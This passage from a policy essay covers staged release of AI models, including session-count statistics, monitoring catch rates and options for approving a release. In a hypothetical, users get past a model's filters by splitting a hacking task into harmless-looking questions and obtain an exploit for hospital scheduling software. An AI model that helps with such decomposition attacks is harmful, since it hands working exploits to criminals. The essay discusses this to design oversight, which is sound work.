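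The written record comes from the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues. They want staff to record the challenge to a decision before the decision is made, because an objection written up afterwards shows only that somebody disagreed. A supervisor would keep the critics' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. The company could withhold details from the public summary, but only for a stated reason and a stated period. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

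In the template, an approval lapses after six months unless the approver renews it, which makes regular review hard to avoid. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public institutions review their AI controls every three or six months and agree in advance on triggers that would automatically restrict or suspend a system. This is a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be badly aimed but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Xavier is writing about governments that use AI, but a developer faces the same dilemma.

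### How many sessions does a step need?

Suppose a model causes some harm in one session out of 10,000, and that sessions are independent. The chance that 10,000 sessions pass without the harm is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A release step of 10,000 sessions therefore has about a 63% chance of revealing the harm at least once. With 30,000 sessions, the chance is about 95%.

The 3/*n* limit used earlier for small drug trials comes from the same arithmetic. If *n* sessions produce no harm, the highest plausible rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

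Drug regulators have long used such figures to decide how many people a trial needs. The European Medicines Agency's guideline *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. If 100 patients take such a drug for a year without a serious side effect, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. The agency expects about 1,500 people to receive the drug before approval, and does not expect trials to measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

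That standard would be too loose for a popular AI model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would probably happen about three times in a release step of 30,000 sessions, but about 1,000 times a week in a service with ten million weekly sessions.

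Monitoring also misses some harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" means little without knowing how thoroughly the researchers looked. If monitoring catches half the cases, the developer needs twice as many sessions for the same chance of detecting a harm. The developer can estimate the share caught by planting known bad sessions in the logs and counting how many its monitors find. The table shows approximately how many sessions are needed for a 95% chance of detecting a harm at least once.

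| True rate of harm | Monitoring catches every case | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

Some harms that follow a release would have happened without it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a group anyway, so they added a comparison group. Criminals may likewise attack a hospital that happens to use a new model, and the developer can judge the model's role only by comparing that hospital with similar ones that don't use the model.

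The rule of three also assumes that staff know which harm they are looking for and fix the number of sessions in advance. In practice they worry about failures nobody has imagined, and they check the results as they arrive. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by building on a classic method, the Good-Turing estimate. This method estimates the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, that chance is about 0.12%.

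Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding sessions, their method gave tighter limits than a simple correction of the older method. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and even a small chance of a new failure may be unacceptable if the failure could be disastrous.

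#### Where counting fails

Counting sessions cannot rule out rare catastrophes. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a billion sessions, a developer would need three billion sessions without a case. Waiting for a first case would also be a bad test, because that case might kill thousands of people.

The assumption that sessions are independent does not hold for determined attackers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. Testers give an AI agent ten attempts at each milestone, and all 40 fail. The researchers then calculate how many real-world attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

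The number of attempts the test record supports depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The record supports at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. Human attackers using a model can usually save their work, so their situation is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which the test itself cannot show.

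Early users are also a poor guide to later ones because wider access brings in more malicious users, as *Beyond Release* (2025) notes. Li and colleagues' method can adjust for known differences between test tasks and real ones, but if the sample includes no criminals, no adjustment can reveal what they would do.

Session counts are therefore useful mainly for fairly common, accidental harms. For misuse and catastrophes, the template relies more on experts who try to break the safeguards and on whether the safety case survives criticism.

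### A hypothetical release

A hypothetical model called Heron is good at finding software flaws. Its developer lists three dangers: Heron might contact outside systems without permission, damage a customer's systems by mistake, or help a criminal break into someone else's. Staff test their monitoring by planting bad sessions in the logs, and it catches half of them. They want a 95% chance of noticing at least one case of any accidental harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, so each release step needs at least 60,000 sessions.

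| Step | Planned size | Main pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 500 employees; 60,000 sessions over four weeks | Heron contacts no outside system without permission | Pass |
| Vetted organisations | 50 organisations; 60,000 sessions over four weeks | Heron's mistakes cause no serious damage | Pass |
| Limited public group | 20,000 people; 400,000 sessions over four weeks | Nobody gets a working exploit past the filters | Fail in the second week |
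| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms | All three pass marks, with a review after six months | Postponed |

The vetted organisations use Heron's full hacking functions, while filters block most of these for the public. In the second week of public use, monitoring flags three accounts. Their owners had split a hacking task into harmless-looking questions, and obtained a working exploit for software that hospitals use to schedule operations. The decision then goes back through the cycle:

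1. **Implementation:** An engineer on duty immediately switches off code analysis for the public group, without needing anyone's approval. The 50 organisations keep their access, because their approval depended on vetting and not on the filters.
2. **Evaluation:** Evaluators find that staff ran the filters exactly as planned. The plan was wrong, so the decision returns to formulation. If somebody had set a filter incorrectly, staff could have corrected it and resumed under the existing approval.
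3. **Formulation:** The release team compares removing code analysis, offering it only to people who prove their identity, and building a filter that examines an account's whole history. It chooses the new filter, and outside testers try to defeat it.
4. **Legitimation:** The earlier approval covered the old filter, so the approver has to decide again. A hospital association objects that the scheduling software has no fix yet. The approver agrees and delays the restart until its maker has issued one.
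5. **Implementation:** The public step starts again, with its session count at zero. Sessions under the old filter are poor evidence about the new one.

Nobody at the 50 organisations had discovered the technique, because they already had the functions that the filters blocked. Making that step twice as long would not have helped.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a similar process, in which a developer whose model failed a danger test would pause some of its work and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Other developers would hear about the problem and pause related work too. Heron's developer should at least warn its competitors, since the same trick might work on their models.

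If the repair takes three weeks and the second attempt succeeds, Heron reaches the general public 17 weeks after internal use began, instead of 12. If monitoring catches half of accidental harms, their true rate could still be 1.5 per 100,000 sessions even after 400,000 sessions with none detected. That would be about 150 harms a week in a service with ten million weekly sessions, so monitoring has to continue after general release.

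### Three ways to legitimate the release

The approver could be the company itself, an outside body with a veto, or a public authority acting under statute. The comparison below is a judgement based on how each design works and on published proposals.

| | Company approval with published reasons | Outside body with a veto | Public authority under statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days | Probably weeks, depending on staff and access | Weeks or months, unless the law sets deadlines |
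| **Secrecy** | The company protects its secrets and chooses what the public sees | Reviewers can see company secrets, but have more trouble getting classified information | Officials can use classified information, but may also classify too much |
| **Independence** | Low, because the people who approve the launch may profit from it | Depends on who pays, appoints and dismisses the reviewers | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure |
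| **Accountability** | To owners, and to courts after some harms | To whoever wrote its contract or licence | To courts and legislators, and through them to voters |

A company can start publishing its reasons for release decisions without waiting for a contract or a law, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues put publication first in their plan. Publishing them would improve on existing approval chains, where the public often can't tell who made a decision, but the company would still be judging itself.

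An outside body needs substantial access to the model and the power to block its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A veto based on the lowest level would offer little protection against a dangerous model, because the reviewers might never see the evidence that would justify using it.

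Congress is considering private reviewers, but they would have less power than this design needs. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes the Independent Verification Organizations in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The government would license these private auditors, and AI companies would pay them. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The auditor could not suspend the model itself, but the secretary could. Sexton also points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it.

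Auditors who depend on AI companies for income may approve those companies' models without proper scrutiny. Anthropic has suggested a rating and assignment system to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment would probably help more than ratings, because an auditor has little reason to please a company that cannot choose its auditor.

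A public authority has the strongest claim to accept risks on behalf of strangers, if a legislature gave it the power. It also needs enough staff. Sexton calls the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation too small for systematic reviews and wants at least $100 million a year. The memo also warns that agencies can be slow.

Deadlines could limit delay, but the process also needs a rule for what happens when the authority misses one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which a centre must test each model before release but cannot block it. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead, so a centre without enough capacity would let models out before it had finished testing them. If a missed deadline instead meant refusal, officials could block a model by doing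 nothing. A reasonable compromise is to allow the authority one extension of fixed length, if it publishes a reason.

The authority that sets the standard should not also decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds this flaw in the current executive order, which has the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for "covered" models and judge which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while agencies keep the final decision. It says this would take more time and money, but probably a manageable amount, because the centres already have suitable staff and secure buildings.

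The United States has no such statute yet. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulators run the tiers of access themselves. Officials would then handle implementation as well as approval, which could slow every adjustment to a user group.

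The best choice depends on what the model can do. Company approval is enough for a minor update that crosses no danger threshold. For Heron, a public authority should approve the plan before outsiders get access and again before the public does, because people who never chose to use the model could be harmed by it. Until a law creates that authority, an outside body with a contractual veto is the best substitute, although the company could refuse to renew the contract. In all three designs, staff should be able to narrow access immediately and should need approval only to widen it.

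### Delay, company size and false authority

Following the template takes time. Even without a failure, Heron would need 12 weeks to reach the public, at least as long as Anthropic took between any two generations of its Mythos line. To save time, a developer could start using its next model internally while the public was still trying the last one, or admit more users to reach the session count sooner. Some kinds of evidence can't be gathered faster, though. The European Medicines Agency wants some patients to take a drug for a full year because certain harms appear late, and emotional dependence on a chatbot might also take months to notice.

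Delay can also cause harm, since defenders need good tools to fix flaws before criminals find them. The template reduces this harm by giving vetted organisations access after four weeks. Models that cross no danger threshold could skip the middle steps, so the longest process would apply only where a mistake would be most serious.

Large firms would find the template easier to follow than small firms would. They already have safety staff, and they can reach 60,000 sessions in a few days, whereas a start-up might need a year. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply its proposed rules only to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and whose developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon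 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Exempting small companies is risky because one of them may someday build a dangerous model. It would be safer to base the requirements on the model's abilities and let small developers share testing services. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect shared services to narrow the gap but not close it. They also argue that companies must not write the rules they are judged by, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's thresholds, even if those turn out to be sensible.

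The vetted step may also favour large customers. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A small water company could then qualify because people depend on it for water, even if it had no contacts at an AI developer.

The most serious objection is that the template could make a private choice look like a public one. A company could complete every row of the table, publish an impressive record and still decide alone how much risk the public should face. Legislators might then conclude that they did not need to act. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that the government must set binding safety standards because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go.

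Labeling decisions honestly would help a little. A company using the template should call its own decision "approval", state that it acted on its own authority, and name the groups that bear the risk but had no say. It should also publish how many of its decisions changed after an objection. If none have changed after 20 releases, readers would have good reason to suspect the procedure is mostly for show.

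These measures cannot give a company a public mandate, but a government process doesn't automatically have one either. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticises the federal framework for its secrecy. A public authority would have to publish its pass marks and reasons too, or people would have to take its decisions on trust, as they now do with a company's.
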